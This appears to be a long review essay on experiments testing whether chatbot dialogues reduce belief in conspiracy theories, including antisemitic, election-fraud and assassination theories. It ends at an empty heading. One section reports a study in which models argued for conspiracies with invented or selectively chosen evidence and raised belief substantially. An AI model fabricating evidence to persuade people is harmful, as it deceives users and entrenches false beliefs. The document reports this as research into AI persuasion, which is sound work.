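If the effect depended on people seeing AI as neutral or unusually knowledgeable, it should shrink when they think a human is writing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which wrote in a more human-like style for half of them. Neither the label nor the style significantly changed the effect.

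The disguise only partly worked. In the expert group, 45 per cent later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly meant a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 against 42.7 per cent), but there was still no difference between the labels when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

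*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief more when people thought it was human, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The 554 participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and were recruited for their negative attitudes towards the vaccine. Talking to a chatbot labelled as AI lowered belief by 7.9 points more than a control conversation did (5.4 to 10.4). Belief fell by a further 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2) when people thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

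Part of that advantage may have arisen because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade in general, and equally wary people remained in the AI group. The two experiments also covered different topics, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that opinion of chatbots had worsened by the time they collected their data. Whichever explanation is right, neither experiment supports the idea that the AI label helps.

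Distrust of AI still seems to reduce the effect. *Just the facts* combines its second experiment with the two from 2024 and finds that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with a treatment effect 2.1 points larger (1.1 to 3.2). People whose trust was well below average still moved by about 10.7 points. Others can also encourage distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a strong warning about the model's bias rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than people who received no warning. An extremist movement could easily give its members such a warning before they open a chatbot.

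A human could in principle deliver the same arguments, which is good news for work with extremists. But few people know enough to answer whatever claim comes up. The invented humans were also outsiders with respectable jobs, so these experiments can't show how a member would respond to someone from inside the movement.

Boissin and colleagues also tested beliefs that experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Participants who named no conspiracy theory supplied one of these instead. Belief in them fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories, a difference of 5.1 points (2.8 to 7.5). There was no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the 5 points was drift. The comparison is also between different people, who were not randomly assigned their beliefs. Still, the two falls should have been about the same if evidence worked equally well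 on any false factual claim, so the kind of belief seems to matter even when all the beliefs can be checked.

### When the model argues for the conspiracy

All the evidence so far has come from models that were mostly telling the truth, which leaves open whether people respond to good evidence or to anything that looks like it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) addressed this with three experiments on 2,724 Americans. The revised paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), adds a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 participants.

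Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, they used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when it argued against it. The difference in size was too small to distinguish from chance. Results were similar with the ordinary GPT-4o, with belief rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9.

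A fact-checking model classified 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false, so on average, being right gave the model no advantage with these people. They even rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues explain that people cannot check a stream of claims mid-conversation, so an invented fact can work as well as a real one. Specific, relevant material therefore persuades listeners if they accept it as factual, even if it is false.

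Truth showed some sign of an advantage among the people who changed most. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. Truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking lowered the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while the models that promoted it raised that share by less than 9 points. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake, but in an extremist forum, repeating the claim may improve their reputation.

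Corrections worked well. After the model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a new conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction came in the same session, before participants could repeat the new belief to friends or hear it from them. It also revealed that the first model had misled them, which gave them a reason to reject its claims even before hearing the rebuttal.

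In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, which also helped. Promoting the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6), while debunking it still lowered belief by 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3). The increase was smaller partly because in some conversations the model refused to argue for the theory, and in those it often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for the theory using accurate claims, it was still somewhat persuasive, because it could select true facts and leave out their context. The "Great Replacement" theory is well suited to this method because some of its demographic figures are roughly right.

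The revised paper corrects the January abstract, which described the three experiments as preregistered. The researchers did not register the third separately and now treat its results as exploratory. The fourth experiment is further evidence that restrictions can work. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points even among people it was supposed to convince of them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

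These participants were undecided, so they resemble someone who has just come across a movement's claims more than someone who has joined. At that stage, a recruiter using a chatbot could probably shift a person's beliefs about as much as a debunker using one, unless the developer has restricted the model.

### From evidence to identity

*Just the facts* concludes that its results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view that people believe whatever suits their motives. That seems right for the beliefs it covers. But the finding that facts are the active ingredient doesn't show that identity is irrelevant, because the experiments compare ways of arguing while keeping the kind of commitment the same. They can't show whether any of those arguments would work on a different kind of commitment.

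Everyone in the analysis had volunteered a claim about the world. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 1,828 of 3,988 entrants for naming no conspiracy belief. Someone who wanted minorities expelled but did not believe in any conspiracy would have been excluded.

As in 2024, no study arm was designed to meet the needs behind a belief. The model without facts discussed victims' feelings but was not instructed to show the believer respect, so its poor result is only weak evidence that such needs are unimportant.

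The second experiment included the study's closest measure of social ties, a question about whether participants' friends or relatives had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, compared with about 13 points overall. The effect clearly persists in this group, but it is less certain whether agreement weakens it. Each standard deviation of agreement reduces the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval running from a reduction of 4.8 to an increase of 1.2. At the unfavourable end, a person two standard deviations above the average in agreement would see an effect of just over 3 points instead of 13.

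The single message's effect fell from 13.3 points among people with relatively little agreement around them to 6.0 among those with a lot, a statistically significant drop. The drop did not differ reliably between the two formats, and the researchers ran these tests only after seeing the data. Even so, the figures fit a modest role for social ties better than none. Belonging to a group that expels doubters is also a much stronger tie than having a relative who agrees about the moon landings.

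Evidence may also change attitudes that are not factual beliefs. *Just the facts* cites experiments by Lin and colleagues on elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers were much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. A preference for a candidate is not a factual belief, but people have factual reasons for it, as they can for violence they see as self-defence.

To find out whether identity limits the effect, researchers would have to vary the type of commitment people hold as well as the argument they hear. They could compare a debunking dialogue with a conversation about belonging among sympathisers of one movement, some attached mainly to its claims and others mainly to its people. If the debunking dialogue lowered belief in everyone but weakened attachment only in those who cared mainly about the claims, facts would be producing the effect and identity would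 be limiting it.

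## Dialogues about antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test for debunking dialogues than theories about hidden aliens or the Kennedy assassination, because people who believe them may also dislike Jews or have friends who do. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the dialogues on these beliefs and also asked participants how they felt about Jews. This is the closest any published study has come to testing the dialogues on beliefs central to an extremist ideology. But the participants were ordinary members of an online survey panel, and the researchers did not ask whether they belonged to any movement.

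### Choosing the believers

In January 2025, 2,432 American adults completed the opening survey and passed an attention check. About a third were Democrats, a third Republicans and a third independents. They rated six antisemitic theories from 0 to 100, along with other conspiracy theories and several real conspiracies. The six theories were:

- a secretive group with strong Jewish influence controls governments and media
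- powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events
- someone engineered the COVID-19 pandemic to enrich Jewish heads of drug companies
- the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated
- Jewish interest groups are changing the American population to tip elections
- Israeli operatives carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001

Half of the sample, 1,224 people, rated at least one of these theories above 50 and went on to the experiment. The theory about powerful families was the most popular. Holocaust denial was the least popular, but 267 people rated it above 50.

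In the 2024 study, people had to name a conspiracy theory themselves, whereas here they could qualify by agreeing with a sentence the researchers had written. Some people agree with survey statements easily, so the group probably includes a few who had never thought much about the matter. The next step reduced this problem. Each person saw the theory they had rated highest and then, as in 2024, explained in their own words what they believed and why, and rated a summary of that answer. Among those who went on to debate their theory, the average starting rating was about 82, so most of them were more than slightly above the midpoint.

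Participants' reasons varied a great deal. For example, 112 people discussed the theory about changing the population, a version of the "Great Replacement", and 60 per cent of the claims they made in its favour were each made by only one person. A single leaflet written for all 112 would have missed most of their reasons.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers instructed the model to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding people. The second group discussed the pros and cons of working from home with the same model. The third also discussed working from home, then received a short message with no counterarguments, saying that an AI had assessed their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

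In *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, a talk on the experiment, Rand lists some of the model's arguments. Against Holocaust denial, it cited the Nazis' own records, censuses from before and after the war, and Raul Hilberg, a Jewish historian whose estimate of the dead was lower than the usual one. Against the claim about migration, it pointed out that the biggest lobbies for immigration are farming, technology and other business interests, and that immigration policy swung back and forth under Obama, Trump and Biden.

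Other arguments on the list are weaker. One was that Jews are too small a share of the population to control anything, but the theory is about a small secret elite. The model also used the billions that George Soros's foundations have given away as evidence against pure self-interest, but many believers regard those grants as the manipulation. Belief still fell, which suggests that the stronger arguments were enough or that participants did not look for flaws in the weaker ones.

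### How far belief fell

| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Compared with the unrelated chat | Compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the focal belief | 13.1 (10.5 to 15.7) | 9.3 (6.4 to 12.1) |
| Fall in belief in the listed theory | 11.7 (8.4 to 15.0) | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.4) |
| Rise in favourability towards Jews, everyone | 0.95 (−0.59 to 2.49) | 0.46 (−1.02 to 1.94) |
| Rise in favourability towards Jews, the 266 who began unfavourable | 7.3 (3.5 to 11.2) | 6.1 (2.1 to 10.0) |

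The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. The fall of 13.1 points is 16 per cent of starting belief, which is between the results of the two 2024 studies. The result held when Rabb and colleagues assumed that people who left partway through had not changed their minds. They also found a similar pattern for each of the six theories. Similarly, in *Just the facts*, the effect of the standard dialogue did not vary reliably between eight groups of topics.

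Rabb and colleagues conclude that evidence can weaken belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories despite the theories' long history and ties to prejudice. That seems right for the average person who endorses one in a survey. It is less clear that these beliefs are as easy to change as the conspiracy beliefs studied earlier, because the experiments used different models and identified believers differently. A fair test would use the same model for both kinds of theory in one sample and match participants on how strongly they believed.

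### The bare statement as a check on polite answers

The message without arguments addresses a limitation of the 2024 experiment, in which only the dialogue group could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Here the third group could guess too, because the researchers' AI had just called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. If people lowered their ratings only to please the researchers, the message should have reduced ratings about as much as the dialogue did.

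The difference between the two columns of the table implies that the bare statement lowered the focal belief by just under 4 points, compared with 13 for the dialogue, so roughly 70 per cent of the dialogue's effect remains after subtracting the statement's effect. Rabb and colleagues argue that this rules out the possibility that participants were only trying to please the researchers, and they cite earlier work that found very little of this behaviour in online survey experiments.

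That goes slightly too far, because the check works only if both groups felt equal pressure to give the desired answer. Someone who has read several hundred words of patient rebuttal may feel more obliged to concede something than someone who has read a single message. People who are told that their belief is dangerous may also get annoyed and defend it, which would hide any wish to please. Still, the 9-point gap is large, and belief remained lower a month later, when participants had less reason to be polite. Most of the immediate fall was probably real.

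It is also somewhat unclear what the third group experienced. In his talk, Rand describes a conversation in which the AI tried to debunk the theory without evidence or arguments. The written study, which is more detailed, describes a chat about working from home followed by a message. If Rand's description were right, the comparison would be a stricter test, because both groups would have discussed their theory with a model that opposed it.

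The study's descriptions of the message also differ. According to the methods section, the message called the belief a conspiracy theory and said that such theories are dangerous, but according to the discussion, it also called the belief antisemitic. This difference hardly matters for the ratings of belief, but it does matter for the ratings of Jews. A message that never mentioned antisemitism would have given people little reason to think the researchers wanted them to like Jews more, whereas three rounds of argument about Jews would have given them plenty. The message is therefore a weaker check on the ratings of Jews than on the ratings of belief.

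### Feelings towards Jews

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how favourably they viewed Jews and ten other groups, from 0 (very unfavourably) to 100 (very favourably). Although belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 13 points, the debunking dialogue did not significantly change the average rating of Jews across all participants. The estimated rise was 0.95 points, and the interval excludes an average improvement of more than about 2.5 points.

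One reason is that most of these people did not report disliking Jews. In the full survey, people who endorsed more of the antisemitic theories rated Jews less favourably, and this link was stronger than for other conspiracy theories. But of the 1,224 who endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, only 266, or 22 per cent, rated Jews below 50. Some of the others may have hidden their dislike. Many probably believe something about the Rothschilds or Soros without applying it to Jews in general, so they had little hostility for a dialogue to reduce.

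Among the 266, the dialogue raised favourability by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, publicised this as a 25 per cent increase. That implies a starting average of about 29, so the group's average rose to roughly 37, which is still on the unfavourable side of the scale.

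The two results are arithmetically consistent. If about a fifth of participants rose by 7.3 points and the overall average rose by 0.95, the remaining four-fifths must have fallen by slightly less than a point on average, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

The subgroup result is more credible than most findings of this kind. Before collecting data, Rabb and colleagues preregistered a test of whether the effect depended on how people felt about Jews at the start, so they did not find the result by trying one subgroup after another. The cut at 50 is the midpoint of the scale, and a model that used the full range of starting ratings showed the same pattern. The p-value is below 0.001, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

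Despite the preregistration, the sample was small. The 266 people were split into three groups of about 90, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 11.2 points. The test on all participants found no effect, so the claim about prejudice depends entirely on this subgroup. Researchers also tend to emphasise the subgroup that stands out, and the first estimate for such a subgroup is usually too high. They could run a straightforward replication by recruiting only people who rate Jews unfavourably, with a few hundred in each group, and making the change in that rating the main outcome.

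### The most hostile participants

The debunking dialogue lowered belief less among participants who started with a less favourable view of Jews. Rabb and colleagues found strong evidence for this (p = 0.001) using a statistical model that let the effect vary with participants' starting views. The effect was also smaller among the quarter of participants with the highest average belief across all six theories. This result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), although Rabb and colleagues count it as a clear improvement to the model.

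They describe the dialogue as "somewhat less effective" for these people, which means it still worked. In 2024, the dialogue also worked, but less well, for people who called their theory extremely important. Political party made no reliable difference here.

The people whose beliefs were hardest to change were thus also the people whose feelings improved. This looks contradictory at first. The first of the three predictions in the opening section was that if feelings improve because a false belief has weakened, they should improve most where belief fell furthest, but the opposite happened across these participants.

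At least two explanations are possible. One is that belief affects feelings only in people who are hostile because of the belief. Someone who rates Jews at 85 and suspects the Rothschilds can drop the suspicion and still rate Jews at 85, while someone who rates them at 25 may soften after becoming only slightly less confident in the conspiracy theory. A smaller fall in belief could then easily produce a larger change in feeling.

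The other explanation is that the conversation improved feelings toward Jews for reasons that had little to do with the conspiracy theory. For instance, hostile people may rarely read several hundred words that describe Jews as an ordinary minority with ordinary disagreements, and doing so could have been enough. One could test this by checking whether, within the group of 266, the people whose belief fell most also warmed most. Rabb and colleagues do not report that analysis, and it would be suggestive at best, because easily persuaded people might change both ratings for unrelated reasons.

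### What remained after a month

Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 of the 1,224 participants answered a follow-up survey, with similar response rates across the three groups. In the group that had the debunking dialogue, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. Belief therefore fell by 14.9 points at first, and 12.0 points of that drop, or 80 per cent, remained. Rabb and colleagues also report, correctly but using a different measure, that 49 per cent of the effect remained.

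The 49 per cent is a persistence coefficient, a measure they took from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. If t0 is a person's rating before the conversation, t1 the rating straight after it and t2 the rating at follow-up, the method fits this equation to the participants' answers:

(t2 − t0) = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

The persistence coefficient is b1. It is 1 if people who changed by an extra 10 points at first are still 10 points further along at the follow-up, and 0 if the first change tells you nothing about the later one. An invented example with two people shows how it can differ from the share of the drop that remains:

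| | Before | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who had the debunking dialogue | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Person who chatted about work | 80 | 80 | 74 |

The first person's belief dropped by 20 points and is still down by 16, so 80 per cent of the drop remains. But the second person, who heard no rebuttal, has drifted down by 6 points. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 points after the conversation to 10 now, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. The shared drift goes into b0 and does not count as persistence.

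Rabb and colleagues say this is the main reason their figures differ. Over the month, belief rose only slightly in the dialogue group, while it fell among the controls. Some decline among the controls was likely, as in 2024, because the researchers had selected all participants for a high first rating. The 80 per cent figure is too high because it includes that decline in the conversation's effect. Taken at face value, the coefficient implies a lasting effect of about 6 points out of 100.

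The coefficient will also be too low if people answered carelessly right after the conversation, because a careless answer looks like a change that later vanished. And it can be above zero even if nobody was persuaded. Suppose a person's settled rating of Jews is 40, but they click 30 in the first survey and 40 in the next two. Their rating rises by 10 points and is still 10 points higher a month later, although their opinion never changed. Including the first rating in the equation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

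Lin and colleagues defend the method with simulations covering 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and decay. Comparing the two treatment groups at follow-up gave a significant result in 41 per cent of them, while the persistence coefficient was significant in 85 per cent. In these simulations, however, every immediate change was genuine and part of it always lasted. They therefore show that the method is good at detecting real persistence, but not how often it would report persistence when there was none. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but consider it unlikely that something else caused both changes, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings.

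Their own experiment on the 2024 American presidential election shows how much the choice of method can affect the result. The coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34 and highly significant. But in a direct comparison of the groups more than a month later, the remaining effect was 26 per cent of the original and not significantly different from zero.

The direct comparison is safer evidence of what the conversation caused, because it relies on the random assignment. Rabb and colleagues made this comparison as an additional analysis. The groups still differed significantly at follow-up in their belief in the antisemitic theories. But among people who began with unfavourable feelings towards Jews, assignment to treatment did not significantly predict later ratings of Jews, even though the persistence coefficient was 0.53.

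Whether the warmer feelings lasted is unknown. If 53 per cent of the 7.3-point improvement remained, the lasting effect would be just under 4 points. The follow-up was too small to detect that reliably, since the margin of error in this subgroup was already about 4 points either way in the first survey, before anyone had dropped out.

### ADL's role and the lack of peer review

ADL published the study on its website on 20 November 2025. In its press release, *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), ADL credits "independent researchers supported by ADL" but does not explain what the support was or whether ADL influenced the design. Journalists described a closer relationship. JTA (2025), a Jewish news agency, called the researchers affiliates of ADL's Center for Antisemitism Research, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the centre's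 researchers had conducted the study. ADL's description fits the author list better, since the list includes Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the academics who ran the 2024 experiment. The six theories came from reports on online extremism by ADL and the Southern Poverty Law Center, another American organisation.

ADL has an interest in the result. Matt Williams, who heads the centre, told JTA that ADL was trying to persuade the companies behind the major AI platforms to use its expertise. Random assignment and a registered plan leave a sponsor little room to influence the main comparisons, but a sponsor can still choose which ones to publicise. The press release reports the 25 per cent gain among unfavourable participants but, like the study's abstract, omits the finding that average feelings did not change. JTA then reported that people who used the chatbot felt more favourable towards Jews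 and that the effects were still strong a month later. The first claim is wrong for the average participant, and the second is unproven for feelings.

The Jerusalem Post also called the study peer-reviewed. But two days after the study's release, Rand (2025) announced it to a laboratory mailing list as a working paper, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* is publicly listed as a preprint, with no journal given.

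Some inconsistencies suggest an unfinished draft. The text describes a questionnaire with 17 statements about conspiracies, but the list of materials has 15. The main text reports that antisemitic remarks during the conversation did not affect how much people's beliefs changed, but according to the supplement, the planned test of this was impossible. These inconsistencies don't threaten the main result, though a referee would ask about them.

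### Whether the false belief causes the prejudice

Rabb and colleagues argue that if debunking a conspiracy theory reduces hostility to Jews, such theories must help to cause the hostility. They cite a British experiment in which exposing 57 people to the story that Jews stayed away from work on 11 September 2001 made them more prejudiced. The two experiments are better evidence of this than a survey correlation, because the researchers changed what people heard and then observed how they felt.

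However, Rabb and colleagues randomly assigned the conversation rather than the belief, and the conversation may have changed feelings in other ways. For example, participants may have learned how few Jews there are, or that Jewish historians had argued over the number of Holocaust victims. They may also have been in a better mood after a courteous exchange. Participants rated ten other groups too, which could help test this. If their ratings of Muslims and atheists rose just as much, the cause would be something more general than doubt about a Jewish plot. Rabb and colleagues report only the effect on ratings of Jews.

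Other research shows that a chatbot can reduce prejudice without debunking anything. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, a working paper by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, 1,108 Americans talked with an AI about either smartphones or undocumented immigration. The immigration conversation encouraged participants to see things from another person's perspective and reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Five weeks later, prejudice ratings were still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Warmer feelings after a conversation therefore don't prove that a false belief was sustaining the hostility.

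Some people probably dislike Jews partly because they think Jews are plotting against them, so it is still plausible that a good rebuttal makes them dislike Jews somewhat less. That doesn't mean it weakens an extremist commitment. A person whose rating of Jews rises from 29 to 37 may still want them out of public life, and may have the same friends and read the same forums as before. Rabb and colleagues did not ask about any of this or about violence, and did not observe what participants did afterwards.

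Each conversation also addressed only one theory. Of the 1,224 believers, 556 endorsed at least three of the six, so nearly half held at least two theories that their conversation did not address. Participants rated all six again at the follow-up, but Rabb and colleagues report results only for the theory each person had discussed. In the 2024 study, doubts about one theory spread slightly to others. The follow-up ratings could show whether this also happens when the theories all accuse the same people and the believer already dislikes them.

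Williams takes a more optimistic view of antisemitism. He told JTA that people should think of it less as a feeling about Jews and more like a feeling about Bigfoot, because the problem is an imaginary figure, "the Jew", who has little to do with actual Jews. That description reasonably fits the 78 per cent of believers who did not rate Jews unfavourably, but it fits poorly for an organised antisemite, who has picked out real people as the enemy and has comrades who agree. Such a person may also refuse to talk to the chatbot. Rabb and colleagues warn that some people could see a debunking AI as part of the conspiracy.

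## Election denial, the Kirk assassination and support for violence

Rabb and colleagues asked people how they felt about Jews, but not whether they wanted anyone harmed. Two other sets of debunking dialogues dealt with the beliefs that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and that a hidden plot was behind the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One of these sets included questions about political violence.

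The election claim has the clearest connection to violence. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) attributes the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 to false claims of fraud. But most people who believed those claims did not take part, so the attack is weak evidence of how much support for violence would fall if belief in them weakened.

### Election deniers before the 2024 vote

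Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited Republicans online for *Dialogues on Democracy* before the 2024 presidential election and asked them about the integrity of the 2020 election. The paper's supplement covers 1,768 people who endorsed a fraud claim (1,170 in Study 1 and 598 in Study 2), while its abstract gives 1,802. The average age was 56, and 87 per cent had voted for Trump in 2020.

Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 election result. As in the 2024 experiment, they also rated an AI summary of their own claim. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the claim, answering each person's reasons. In Study 1, the comparison group talked to a model that contradicted them but was instructed not to use reasoning or counterevidence. Study 2 kept this comparison group, explicitly banned its model from using facts as well, and added a control group that debated whether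 cats or dogs make better companions.

| Outcome | Study 1: tailored facts compared with bare contradiction | Study 2: tailored facts compared with the chat about pets |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud changed the 2020 result (0 to 100) | −3.7 (−6.2 to −1.3) | −3.6 (−6.4 to −0.8) |
| Participant's own claim (0 to 100) | −4.1 (−6.7 to −1.5) | −4.4 (−7.1 to −1.8) |
| Distrust of the coming 2024 count (1 to 5) | +0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) | −0.10 (−0.26 to 0.06) |
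| Warmth to own party minus warmth to the other (−100 to 100) | −0.6 (−3.2 to 2.0) | −3.5 (−7.8 to 0.9) |

The brackets show approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. Belief fell by only about 4 points in both studies. The comparison groups finished at about 80 out of 100 on the main question, so after the dialogue the typical participant still thought that fraud had probably changed the result.

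In the 2024 experiment, belief fell by 10.6 points among people who brought up election fraud themselves. Hopkins and colleagues may have found a smaller drop because they studied only Republicans, for whom the claim is tied to their party, while the same candidate was running again. Another possible reason is that their main question was about a general conclusion rather than the participant's own statement, but that can't explain the whole gap because belief in those statements fell only slightly more.

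Evidence can weaken election denial despite party loyalty. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), a large volume of balanced factual information raised Republicans' general confidence in American elections, and the increase lasted. The dialogues may have given people too little information, but quantity alone is an uncertain explanation because in *Just the facts*, short replies with a third as many claims worked at least as well as long ones.

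It is also unclear how much the facts contributed to the effect on the main question. In Study 2, the tailored facts lowered that rating by only 1.3 points more than bare contradiction did, well within the margin of error. In the sample that Hopkins and colleagues had preregistered, contradiction lowered it slightly more, by 3.3 points compared with 2.8 for the facts. As expected, only the facts lowered participants' ratings of their own claims. Some people may have softened their answer to the general question because they could tell what the researchers wanted, but needed reasons before they doubted their own claim. The comparison is not clean, since the contradicting model was GPT-4o and the one with facts was GPT-4 Turbo.

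In the chat version of Study 1, 15 per cent of participants who received tailored facts dropped out, compared with 7 per cent of those who received contradiction. In Study 2, between 12 and 15 per cent dropped out of each arm. When the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the effect on the main question stayed at 3.7 points in Study 1 and shrank to 2.9 in Study 2. Both effects remained statistically significant, so dropout probably does not explain them. Dropout is still a practical problem, because a committed believer outside a paid survey can quit even more easily.

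According to the abstract, the people with the strongest beliefs changed most, but the supplement's evidence for this is patchy. In one Study 1 test, the effect of tailored facts on the main rating shrank as starting belief rose (p = 0.03), and the equivalent test in Study 2 found no reliable difference. Those the researchers called die-hards lowered the main rating by about 4 points in both studies, slightly more than everyone else, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the groups. The data do support the weaker claim that the strongest deniers could be influenced.

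According to the abstract, a second treatment, which adapted the arguments to each participant's values, was also effective. Only Study 1 tested it. Compared with bare contradiction, it lowered the main rating by 2.4 points and the rating of the participant's own claim by 2.2, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding participants' values to a factual argument brought no visible gain here, which matters for extremist commitments because one might hope to reach people through what they care about.

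Only participants' beliefs about the 2020 election clearly changed. They were no more confident that officials would count the 2024 votes fairly, the belief that matters most for how people react to the next defeat. They did not reliably feel warmer towards the other party relative to their own. Their intention to vote did not change either, but it started at about 93 out of 100 and had little room to rise. Hopkins and colleagues list no question about violence among their outcomes.

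### Conspiracy theories that were a week old

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether AI dialogues reduce conspiracy belief when little evidence exists yet. The first experiment ran from 16 to 24 July 2024, after a gunman fired on Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July. The second ran from 16 to 18 September 2025, after a gunman killed Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September. The researchers preregistered the main analyses only for the second experiment.

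Within a week of the Butler shooting, half of the people in a national survey had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11 per cent believed it. After Kirk's death, some people blamed Israel, while others suspected a police cover-up or a false-flag operation.

Participants described what they thought had happened. GPT-4o then classified each answer as conspiratorial, possibly conspiratorial or not conspiratorial, and the analysis kept the first two groups, 472 people in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. This test was looser than the 2024 one, which required participants to rate a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. People in the "possibly" group rated the statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy at about 49 on average, so many were suspicious but not convinced.

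Half of the participants were randomly assigned to a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds, which took about seven minutes on average.

A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of sourced information about the event, and the remaining quarter debated cats and dogs with the model.

The models, two versions of Google's Gemini, were trained before the events, so the researchers added a summary of news reports to the instructions. It separated confirmed facts, claims that journalists had already refuted, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the Kirk experiment, the model also had web search. Even so, 34 people received replies wrongly stating that Kirk had not been killed. Only seven of them were among the 1,042 believers, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

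Compared with the chat about pets, the dialogue lowered people's confidence in their own account by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment (4.6 to 10.4). Belief in a cover-up and in hidden factors fell by similar amounts. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. Average confidence was still about 74 out of 100 after the dialogue, compared with about 81 in the control groups.

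More people quit during the debunking dialogue than in the other groups, especially in the Trump experiment, where 32 left the dialogue, compared with 3 in the pet chat group and none in the fact sheet group. The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results, and the estimated effect on people's own accounts remained even under the least favourable dropout pattern.

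New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports an estimate from Cornell University that the dialogue was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. That ratio is unstable because the sheet lowered belief by only 1.4 points in one experiment and 1.0 in the other, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero. A small change in the sheet's effect would change the ratio greatly. On the question about a cover-up of the Trump shooting, the dialogue was only about twice as effective. The difference in points is more informative. In the two experiments, the dialogue lowered people's confidence in their own account by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the sheet did.

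After the Trump shooting, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motive, the share of the model's sentences that used facts or reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than when it argued against older theories. It more often stressed what was still unknown (7.2 points more), recommended reliable sources (6.2 points) and asked open questions (5.2 points). In the Kirk experiment, when more information was available, it argued much as it did against older theories but put more emphasis on the harm conspiracy theories do.

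This slightly complicates the finding that facts are what reduce belief, since belief fell about as much after the Trump shooting as after Kirk's assassination. However, the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and their category of facts and reasoning includes pointing out that a theory has no evidence. People who believed in a new plot also had little evidence to defend, whereas an established movement has had years to collect answers to its critics.

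### Carry-over to later events

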